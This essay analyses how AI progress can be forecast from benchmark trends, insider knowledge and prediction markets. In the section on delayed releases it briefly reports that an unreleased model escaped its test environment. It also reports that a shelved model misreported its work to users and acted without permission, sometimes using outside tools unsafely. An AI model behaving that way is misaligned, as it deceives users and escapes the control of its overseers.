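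Labs' secrets may also matter less for forecasting a year of progress than for forecasting a single release. A lab that makes an advance usually wants to sell it, and once the model is out, its public scores reflect the advance. The trend follows the best model from any company, so if one lab is late, another lab's release may keep the trend going.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, 2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months for six years, while the labs' hardware and training methods changed a great deal.

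### Calculating a forecast from a doubling time

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, and for most tasks it defines the length as the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve that relates task length to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

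If H₀ is the horizon today and D is the doubling time in months, the forecast for t months ahead is:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

In January 2026 the longest published horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, or about 4.8 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. With Kwa's doubling time of seven months, the forecast for a year later is:

4.8 × 2^(12/7) ≈ 16 hours

A doubling time of four months gives about 39 hours, and 3.5 months gives about 52. So the forecaster's main decision is which doubling time to use. In early 2026 there were good reasons to doubt the old one. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours. Using the new estimates, the post *METR Time Horizons* calculated a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the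 older rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024, which suggests the change wasn't limited to METR's coding tasks.

The same post nevertheless predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Labs had recently been expanding reinforcement learning very quickly from a small base, but once it took up a sizable part of their compute, they could no longer expand it faster than their total compute grew. The trend line can't confirm or refute this causal argument in advance.

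The doubling time of METR's time horizon is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. An error that large would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about 1.2 doublings, or roughly five months at a four-month doubling time. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time.

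Equal proportional increases in time horizon aren't equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth in the past could have come from models crossing this range, but that can't explain growth beyond Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours.

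### How forecasters did in 2025

AI Digest's survey of 421 people, which Epoch AI examined, is a fairly direct test of forecasting from public scores. AI Digest, an online publication about AI, released the survey in late 2024 and recruited participants mostly through X and its own newsletter. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Participants forecast results on five benchmarks and the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (December's revenue multiplied by twelve).

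| Measure | Starting figure | After OpenAI's o3 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
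| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined revenue | $4.7 billion | – | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

A RE-Bench score of 0 matches the performance of the code a model starts with, and a score of 1 matches a strong human solution. The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the forecasts for the other three benchmarks missed by 7 to 20 percentage points.

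The last column comes from the participants who also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, so the participants' confidence as a group was about right, but they were overconfident about revenue. The OSWorld percentage probably uses an earlier outcome of 66.3%, which the organisers later revised.

These results support extrapolating from public scores, at least for forecasts one year ahead. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference in the two groups' accuracy. Long-term views seem to have made little difference to how well people forecast the next year.

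Some of the precision is luck, though. The RE-Bench outcome is a score for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and Opus 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.2 might have done better if someone had tested them. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so participants had been forecasting scores on a somewhat different test.

### Forecasts from out-of-date figures

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best reported score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from participants who answered before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, while the median from those who answered afterwards was about 10% too high. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, registered her predictions on 13 December 2024, a week before the announcement. She underestimated progress on FrontierMath and overestimated it on nearly every other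 benchmark, but still finished third out of 421 participants.

The newer figure of 24% was OpenAI's own measurement, while Epoch AI's tests of o3 gave at most 18.7%. The organisers used Epoch AI's measurements to determine the final outcome, so a participant who extrapolated from OpenAI's figure started too high.

Out-of-date information may even have made the median forecast for SWE-Bench Verified more accurate. The median was seven points too high, even though some participants started from an older score, which should have lowered their forecasts. Many of the others expected scores to climb quickly to about 90%, as they often do once models start doing well on a test. If everyone had known about o3, the median would probably have been further off.

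The revenue forecast is the clearest case of a bad starting figure, because the arithmetic is easy to redo. Suppose the median forecaster had expected the same growth from the true total of $6.4 billion instead of the out-of-date $4.7 billion:

$16 billion ÷ $4.7 billion ≈ 3.4

3.4 × $6.4 billion ≈ $21.8 billion

Even with an up-to-date starting revenue figure, the median forecast would have been $8.6 billion too low, compared with $14.4 billion in the actual survey. The old figure thus explains about 40% of the miss. The rest comes from underestimating growth, since revenue rose by a factor of about 4.8 and the median forecast implied 3.4. In a similar calculation, Epoch AI uses threefold growth, the high end of what many participants said they were assuming, and gets a forecast of $19.2 billion.

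A few participants may have thought the question was about total revenue for the year, which would be much lower. Cotra misread it that way but later concluded that the mistake made no difference, because the forecast of about $17 billion came from multiplying the survey's own starting figure.

An out-of-date figure causes a larger error when growth is fast. If a quantity doubles every seven months, a forecaster who unknowingly starts from a four-month-old figure will be about a third too low. If it doubles every four months, the forecast will be half what it should be.

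### A 24-hour forecast that lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the year in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon METR would report by 31 December was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. A 24-hour horizon implies a doubling time of about 5.2 months, measured from Opus 4.5. Cotra deliberately chose a forecast above the long-run trend because growth might recently have sped up.

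In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. On 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra withdrew the forecast as much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon at the end of the year would be over 100 hours.

The measurement alone was weak grounds for such a large change. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower figure implies a doubling time of about 18 months since Opus 4.5, and the higher one about three weeks. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally and gave more weight to results on individual tasks. Of the 19 that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also built browsers and compilers from very precise specifications, work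 that would take a person weeks or months.

Cotra also had a theoretical reason to expect faster growth. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a months-long project usually consists of smaller jobs. Once agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, they might manage much longer projects by splitting them up, and the measured horizon could rise sharply. Cotra doubted that this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project well enough might take two months. But Cotra no longer saw "any solid trend we can extrapolate" to rule out the full automation of AI research that year.

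METR soon ran out of tasks that were hard enough. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Even Cotra's original median of 24 hours was beyond what METR could measure at that point.

In November METR published results from a new set of tasks, some of them much longer, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, states that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

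If a working week is 40 hours, the result is well above the median of Cotra's January forecast, at its 80th percentile, and well below the 100 hours Cotra guessed in March. It is very close to the 39 hours that a four-month doubling time gives for the end of the year. The comparison is loose, because METR changed the tasks and newer models may score higher. Still, extrapolating the faster of the two public trends in January would have been more accurate than either of Cotra's forecasts, and the predicted slowdown hadn't appeared.

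Faisal writes that METR's original chart had a doubling time of about four months, and other news coverage repeated this, but Kwa's figure was seven months. A reader relying on these articles would conclude that progress had hardly sped up.

Cotra's January forecast for the ECI has held up better. The top score was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so Cotra forecast 169. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the top score at 161, slightly below the figure of about 163 that a straight line from January would have given.

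### Benchmarks and ordinary work

METR's tasks have clear goals and answers that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning works especially well for training models on such tasks, so scores may rise faster than models' usefulness elsewhere. In November METR also tried tasks that need judgment. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

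In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons that forecasters infer from ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A large gap is unsurprising, since METR expects horizons on different kinds of work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A constant gap would also leave the trend usable, because forecasters could divide the extrapolated horizon by 33. Naam's more serious finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether the gap will keep widening, but if it does, benchmark trends will become a poor guide to what models can do in practice. Revenue has so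 far been evidence against a widening gap, since in 2025 it grew faster than forecasters expected even though their benchmark forecasts were mostly good.

### Turning a trend into a date

A forecaster predicting when AI will be able to do a particular job needs a threshold as well as a trend. The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

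Much of the change came from public measurements. The group switched to METR's enlarged set of tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both been using a doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo lowered to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

But Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings, which would take roughly six months at a constant four-month doubling time. The group's own model is more complicated and lets the doubling time change. Benchmark results don't show which horizon is enough, so that part of the revision was a judgment.

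By August the group considered this a huge weakness of the method and gave more weight to coding uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up a lab's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median was then November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so the medians alone make the forecasts look much more precise than they are.

The group also checks its forecasts against actual events. In early 2026 it graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 and concluded that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as predicted. *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June, as predicted. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

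The 65% depends a good deal on how the group combined the results. The group averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The time-horizon grade is even less certain. Horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical *AI 2027* trajectory from the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve it originally published, which contained an error.

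In August the group graded the scenario again and estimated 70% to 90%. It had also dropped some older predictions since the first grading, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the change in the estimate can't be attributed to a speed-up alone.

### Jumps with private causes

A trend line changes only after someone publishes a new score. If a lab has found a better method but hasn't released the result, an outsider's extrapolation will be too low, however carefully they fit the data. This happened with o3 in December 2024, when FrontierMath was less than two months old and had hardly any past scores to extrapolate from. It may have happened again with Claude Mythos Preview, since Anthropic kept the research advance behind that model's improvement private.

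Publication delays add to the problem. METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its public chart on 8 May 2026, more than ten weeks after Anthropic's staff started using one. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of about 1.6 in ten weeks, so outsiders would be behind by about that much even if no lab ever had a breakthrough.

Jumps in benchmark scores can average out in trend forecasts a year or more ahead, provided that jumps keep coming about as often as they did in the past. The best FrontierMath score was 2% just before o3, yet a year later the median forecast was almost exactly right. This averaging doesn't help forecast the next release, which may be the one with the jump.

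Forecasting from benchmark trends also fails if the rate of progress changes for a reason that outsiders can't see. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reported on an investigation inside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up.

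Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The AI Futures Project had updated its forecasts less than three months earlier, and even the most aggressive version of its model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. That model already used revenue and coding uplift as well as time horizons, so the failure wasn't limited to benchmark extrapolation. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. After the report, all the group's forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

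Outsiders still can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who by then worked at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted report, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic had said only that it might cross the threshold soon.

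However, the public trend had not obviously changed. METR's November results gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, about what forecasters were already getting from public data at the start of the year. Someone predicting only the time horizons of late 2026 would have lost little accuracy by not knowing what was happening inside Anthropic. For 2027, not knowing could lead to a very large error. A time horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months reaches about 400 hours after a year. If AI-driven research halved the doubling time, it would reach about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time human work.

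## Forecasting from inside the labs

Employees of an AI company can often look up what outsiders have to forecast. An engineer who works on a training run knows the model's size and roughly when the run should end, and a colleague who tests the model knows how capable it is. For the six weeks before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, outsiders were guessing about a model that some of the company's staff were already using at work.

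This advantage grows when labs keep their best models to themselves. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports for the news site Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Mills also reports that an Anthropic mathematician had used one unreleased model, a research version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Anyone who saw the proof before publication could have predicted the announcement with near certainty, while someone extrapolating from public math test scores could at best have given a wide range of dates.

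Insiders also see results that labs never publish. They know which training runs failed and which promising ideas stopped working at larger scale, while outsiders mostly see the successes. Insiders may notice a change in the rate of progress months before it shows up in public scores, as probably happened at Anthropic in 2026.

### What each kind of inside knowledge answers

Insiders know quite different things from one another, and most of what they know is relevant to only one or two of the four forecast questions.

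| What the insider has seen | What it answers best | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The plan for a training run | Size | How capable the model will be |
| Progress and test scores during training | Completion date | Problems that appear only in later tests |
| The finished model in daily use | Capability | When outsiders will get it |
| Launch plans and safety test results | Release date | Later changes of plan |
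| An early-access version, as a partner or tester | Capability | Size, and what the lab is training next |

Few employees probably know all of this about any one model. A tester at a partner company may know what a model can do but not how many parameters it has. A product manager may know when the model is due to launch but not the results of safety tests that could lead the lab to cancel the launch.

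Most of this knowledge also goes out of date within months. Its value for forecasts several years ahead is harder to establish, and the main evidence is a recollection by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario. A reader who returned to it in 2025 thought Kokotajlo had correctly predicted reasoning models, heavy investment in applications that didn't quite work, and the trouble models had acting independently, and asked how speculative the scenario had seemed at the time. Kokotajlo recalled that the predictions had seemed less wild to insiders than to everyone else, and that various acquaintances at Anthropic and OpenAI had thought them about right.

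This is weak evidence, because Kokotajlo was recalling, four years later, what some acquaintances had said about a post, and none of them had attached probabilities to its predictions. It does suggest that people at the labs were less surprised by the following years than most outsiders were, but they may not have needed secret information for that. Kokotajlo says that good forecasting comes from focusing on the right things while few others do and then making fairly basic extrapolations, and following language models was part of lab staff's job in 2021.

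### How a staff poll entered a public forecast

Inside information reaches outside forecasters through leaks, conversations and company reports, sometimes quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked at a staff meeting about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. Siddiqui (2026) soon described the discussion in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, drawing on a Bloomberg report.

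The AI Futures Project's update of August 2026 shows what happens to such information once a forecaster has it. The group wanted to predict the arrival of its Automated Coder from coding uplift, which outsiders can't measure directly. The best number available was the fourfold speed-up from Anthropic's April staff survey, a geometric mean of the answers. (A geometric mean multiplies the answers together and takes a root, so a few enormous answers affect it less than they would an ordinary average.)

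The simplest version of the group's method assumes that uplift minus one, the part of the speed that AI adds, grows exponentially. If U is today's uplift, D is the doubling time of that added part, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, the wait is:

D × log₂(19 ÷ (U − 1))

According to the Anthropic surveys, uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The added part had grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The group thought this was too fast, because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. It recalculated as though the model had arrived when the trend would have produced it, and got about 3.5 months. Using that figure and an uplift of 4 in April 2026:

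3.5 × log₂(19 ÷ 3) ≈ 9 months, or early 2027

Kokotajlo didn't accept the survey's numbers at face value. Kokotajlo's own estimates were an uplift of 2 in August and a doubling time of 5 months:

5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months, or about May 2028

Neither result is the group's published forecast, which came from a more complicated model and two other methods. But the two results show that how much an outsider trusts one staff poll can move the predicted date by more than a year.

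There were good reasons to distrust the poll. It was informal and voluntary, and 130 people answered it on Slack, the company's chat system. People who find AI most useful may be the most willing to respond. Respondents chose from a fixed list of options, and the question included an example with an uplift of 1.25, which may have influenced their answers. Anthropic cautioned against expecting reliable figures from quick reactions, especially since many employees now do different kinds of work than before. An engineer who uses AI to build tools that nobody would have bothered to build by hand may honestly report a large speed-up on work of modest value.

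A constant bias would distort the doubling time less than the uplift itself. If staff always exaggerate the added part by the same factor, its estimated growth rate is still correct. The bias would have to increase over time to create a false trend, which could happen if staff become more enthusiastic as the models improve.

Kokotajlo combined the poll with other evidence. A METR study had found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for all the labour in AI research, and Kokotajlo reasoned that the figure for coding alone should be higher. Lifland adjusted a different part of the model after seeing then-unpublished results from P-Zero Research on how well AI systems judge which experiments are worth running.

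Even a reliable uplift figure would have left it unclear how much faster overall AI progress would be. Greenblatt thought a fourfold speed-up of Anthropic's staff would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Anthropic thought that doubling the rate of progress would take an uplift of about 40-fold, since research also depends on computing power.

### Why finished models stay inside

Insiders who knew that a model was finished used to know roughly when it would come out. In 2026 that inference became less reliable for several reasons, some of them outside the lab's control. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with the government approving access customer by customer. OpenAI's staff could not have learned that release date from an internal schedule.

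The model's abilities caused the next delay. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking capabilities in its upcoming model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

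OpenAI shelved the next model altogether. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in The Wall Street Journal on 28 September, reported that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more often went ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI decided to work on the safety of later models instead, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

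In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) relays Jain's account that the model had become more persistent, an improvement OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. The trait that made GPT-6.1 Astra more capable may therefore have helped keep it from being released. GPT-6 Astra was also delayed because it was unusually capable. Outsiders who take a delay as a sign of a disappointing model could now be exactly wrong.

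Completion dates have also moved. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The pause covered the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). A forecaster who knew every chip OpenAI owned would not have predicted the pause, nor would an employee who had seen the training schedule in July.

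It has become less clear when a model is complete. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separated research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different safeguards for each. Researchers first keep a model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. The company then tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely while staff use it, and adds protections against misuse before outsiders get access. A model can therefore be working in a sandbox for some time before most employees can try it, so two honest insiders might give different completion dates.

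The gap between completion and release also depends on the company. In August Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were good enough to continue without slowing down, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that the two labs might adopt different release schedules. By November Anthropic was telling Mills that it might slow down or hold back, and that it had already delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Some people at both companies were discussing whether to stop releasing frontier models publicly at all. If a lab did that, forecasters could no longer learn about its best models from its release dates.

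Since August, the AI Futures Project has avoided part of this problem by assuming in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate pause doesn't count against them. This makes the forecasts clearer, but anyone who wants an actual date has to estimate the delays separately.

### What release dates tell an outsider

Suppose a lab's best internal model improves at a steady rate and the lab releases each model some months after finishing it. An outsider who assumes the newest public model is the lab's best is then behind, just like someone waiting for METR's results. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month gap means the best internal model's time horizon is about 3.2 times as long as the outsider estimates.

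As long as the gap stays constant, the outsider still gets the growth rate right. A growing gap distorts that too. If it lengthens from 1.5 months to 4.5 over a year, the public sees only nine months of internal progress in twelve months. The doubling time then appears to be:

3.6 × 12/9 = 4.8 months

The outsider would report a slowdown that never happened inside the lab. If the lab then released its backlog and brought the gap back to 1.5 months over the next three months, the outsider would see six months of progress in three. The doubling time would seem to drop to 1.8 months, and the outsider might report a sharp acceleration.

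Anthropic's releases in April 2026 suggest how large the effect can be. Nine days after announcing the restricted Mythos Preview, the company announced Claude Opus 4.7 for general use. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above the earlier trend and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above. The trend was rising by 13.6 points a year, so the public model was about four months behind the restricted one. Someone who looked only at generally available models would have concluded that Anthropic was progressing at its usual pace. Anthropic published the higher score, so in this case outsiders could correct the mistake.

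The absence of a release has also become harder to interpret. If an outsider thinks there is a 70% chance that a lab has a better model ready, and the lab releases 80% of ready models within a month, a month without a release should lower the outsider's estimate to about 32%. If safety problems reduce the release rate to 40%, the same month should lower the estimate only to about 58%. Without the news of GPT-6.1 Astra, an outsider using the old release rate in October 2026 would have become fairly confident that OpenAI had nothing better than GPT-6 Astra.

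Outsiders can partly correct for the gap by watching what labs do with unreleased models. The Riemann proof set a minimum for what Anthropic's internal systems could do in mathematics, and OpenAI has published hundreds of proofs that an unreleased model helped find. However, labs choose which successes to publish, and a proof is weak evidence of ability in other kinds of work. Reports from anonymous employees are broader but much less precise, since "far more powerful" could describe a lead of four months or a year.

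### Employees who bet on their own companies

Insiders' better information doesn't guarantee better forecasts. The largest body of evidence comes from prediction markets that companies ran among their own staff, well before the AI boom.

Google started its prediction markets in April 2005. Each quarter, employees received equal amounts of play money and traded claims on questions such as whether a project would finish on time or how many users Gmail would have. A claim paid one unit if it came true, so its price worked as a probability. At the end of the quarter, Google converted the play money into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 in total. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) analysed 270 of these markets, in which 1,463 employees traded.

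The employees were too optimistic, overpricing outcomes that would be good for Google by about 10 percentage points. The error was much larger in markets with two possible answers. Counting each trade equally, traders priced the good outcome at 46% on average, but it happened only about 20% of the time. The bias came entirely from questions about company news and performance, such as whether an office would open or a project would finish on schedule. Employees showed no such bias when forecasting demand for Google's products, which depended on other people.

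This matters for AI forecasts because a release date is a project deadline. Google advised its teams to set goals they would meet about 65% of the time, so even if the teams followed the advice perfectly, an employee who treated every target as a prediction would have been wrong about a third of the time. New hires were the most optimistic traders. The optimistic bias also grew by about 4.4 points the day after a 2% rise in Google's share price, which looks more like a change of mood than a response to news about particular projects.

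*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) added data from Ford and from Koch Industries, a basic-materials company not named in the 2015 published version. Ford's markets forecast weekly sales of six vehicle lines over 13 weeks. Their mean squared error was 25% lower than that of the company's professional forecasters, though with so little data the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.104). In a second set of markets, Ford's staff predicted which new features focus groups would like, and were much too optimistic about features they had disagreed about among themselves.

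Koch had the best-calibrated markets. It invited 58 hand-picked employees, and the 57 who took part made an average of 220 trades each. Their forecasts showed almost no bias from the beginning. But they were forecasting commodity prices, economic statistics and elections. They had expertise in these subjects but little control over them, so their accuracy is poor evidence that employees can forecast their own projects.

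At Google the optimism was largest in the first quarters and had almost disappeared by late 2007. Experienced traders bet against overpriced claims and earned higher returns, while people who did badly tended to stop trading. Lab employees could learn in a similar way, since AI companies release models every few months and their staff have many chances to compare plans with results. But without a market or written forecasts, employees can easily overlook their mistakes, and a fast-growing lab always has many new hires. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* recounts companies' mixed experience with such markets since then.

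In Google's markets, members of a project team and their friends made about 10% of the trades on that project, and they were more optimistic than the people they traded with. Cowgill and Zitzewitz describe these traders' results in one place as neither systematically profitable nor unprofitable, and in another as worse than average, so by either description they did not systematically profit from being close to the project. Longer-serving software engineers at headquarters, most of whom were not on the team, were less optimistic and made money. The team members may have been overconfident, or they may have wanted their project to look healthy to management, which displayed the prices on the company's internal home page.

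This suggests that someone with contacts at an AI lab should ask the team building a model how large the model is, but ask an experienced engineer on another team when it will ship.

### Opinions that spread from desk to desk

Google's employees did not all have the same inside information. Cowgill and colleagues used the exact positions of desks on four American campuses to test whether employees who sat near each other made similar trades. An employee was 12 to 20% more likely to bet on an outcome if a colleague ten feet away had bet on it. The effect weakened with distance on the same floor, and people on different floors of one building traded no more alike than people in different cities.

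Google's American staff changed offices about every 90 days, which made it possible to test whether sitting close together made employees trade alike or whether similar people had been seated together. Employees' trades resembled those of their current neighbours and of their neighbours from three months earlier, but hardly resembled those of people who would become their neighbours three months later. Sitting close together therefore probably caused the similarity. Professional relationships had a smaller effect, and friendships hardly any.

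The pattern may be weaker for flagship model releases. Many of Google's questions were side topics for the people trading on them, and the researchers suspect this made casual conversation unusually important. News about a lab's main product would presumably also travel through meetings and reporting lines.

Shared opinions still reduce the value of asking many insiders. If n people give answers with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is only as precise as the mean of this many independent answers:

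n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the answers of the 130 people in Anthropic's poll had a correlation of just 0.05, they would be equivalent to about 17 independent answers (130 ÷ 7.45). The true correlation is unknown and could be lower. But an outsider who hears the same release date from three employees should check whether they share an office before treating it as three pieces of evidence.

### The recent record

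AI labs don't appear to publish scored records of their employees' forecasts, so nobody can repeat the Google analysis for 2025 and 2026. The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra allows one informal check. In mid-September, an employee who had seen the launch plan but not the alignment test results might have given a 90% chance of release by the end of October. That forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.81, worse than the 0.25 for an outsider who knew nothing and answered 50%. A colleague who had seen both the plan and the test results might have said 20% and scored 0.04.

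The capabilities of new models have surprised insiders as well. Mills's sources said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. These researchers could test the new models as soon as they existed, but evidently had not expected them to be so good.

Greenblatt, who works outside the labs but sees some unpublished results, has left a clearer record. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt writes that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were well above expectations, and that Opus 4.6 then exceeded expectations already updated for those two models. Greenblatt had also expected progress to be somewhat slower in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to be faster.

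The largest error was about software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Greenblatt had expected models' time horizons on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. The ratio turned out to be around 20, and Greenblatt thought more than 100 was plausible. A model can write its own tests and keep correcting its program until it passes them, so individual mistakes matter much less. Greenblatt had underestimated how much this would help.

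Private evidence helped correct the mistake. Greenblatt had run large projects with a system built to coordinate AI agents, and had seen hacking results and forthcoming work from METR and Epoch AI. Partly for these reasons, Greenblatt raised the estimated probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to slightly below 30%. Readers with access only to published benchmarks would have had less reason to make that change in early 2026, though they too could have seen the run of unexpectedly strong models.

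## Betting markets on release dates

Lab employees usually can't publish a launch date, but they can bet on one anonymously. Polymarket and Kalshi, the two biggest public prediction markets, let people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, such as an AI release. Unlike Google's internal markets, both pay real money and let outsiders trade.

### Why a price might beat any single forecaster

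A market price can combine knowledge that no one person has. One trader might follow chip orders, another might have found a model's name in leaked code, and a third might work at the lab. Anyone who thinks the price is too low can profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Traders don't have to explain themselves or persuade anyone, and those who are often wrong lose money and have less to bet with. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, has said that the platform "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market".

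This argument suits AI releases well because a few people often know the launch date. If one person knows it and a thousand others are guessing, that person's answer hardly changes the median in a survey, but in a market they can bet far more than the others.

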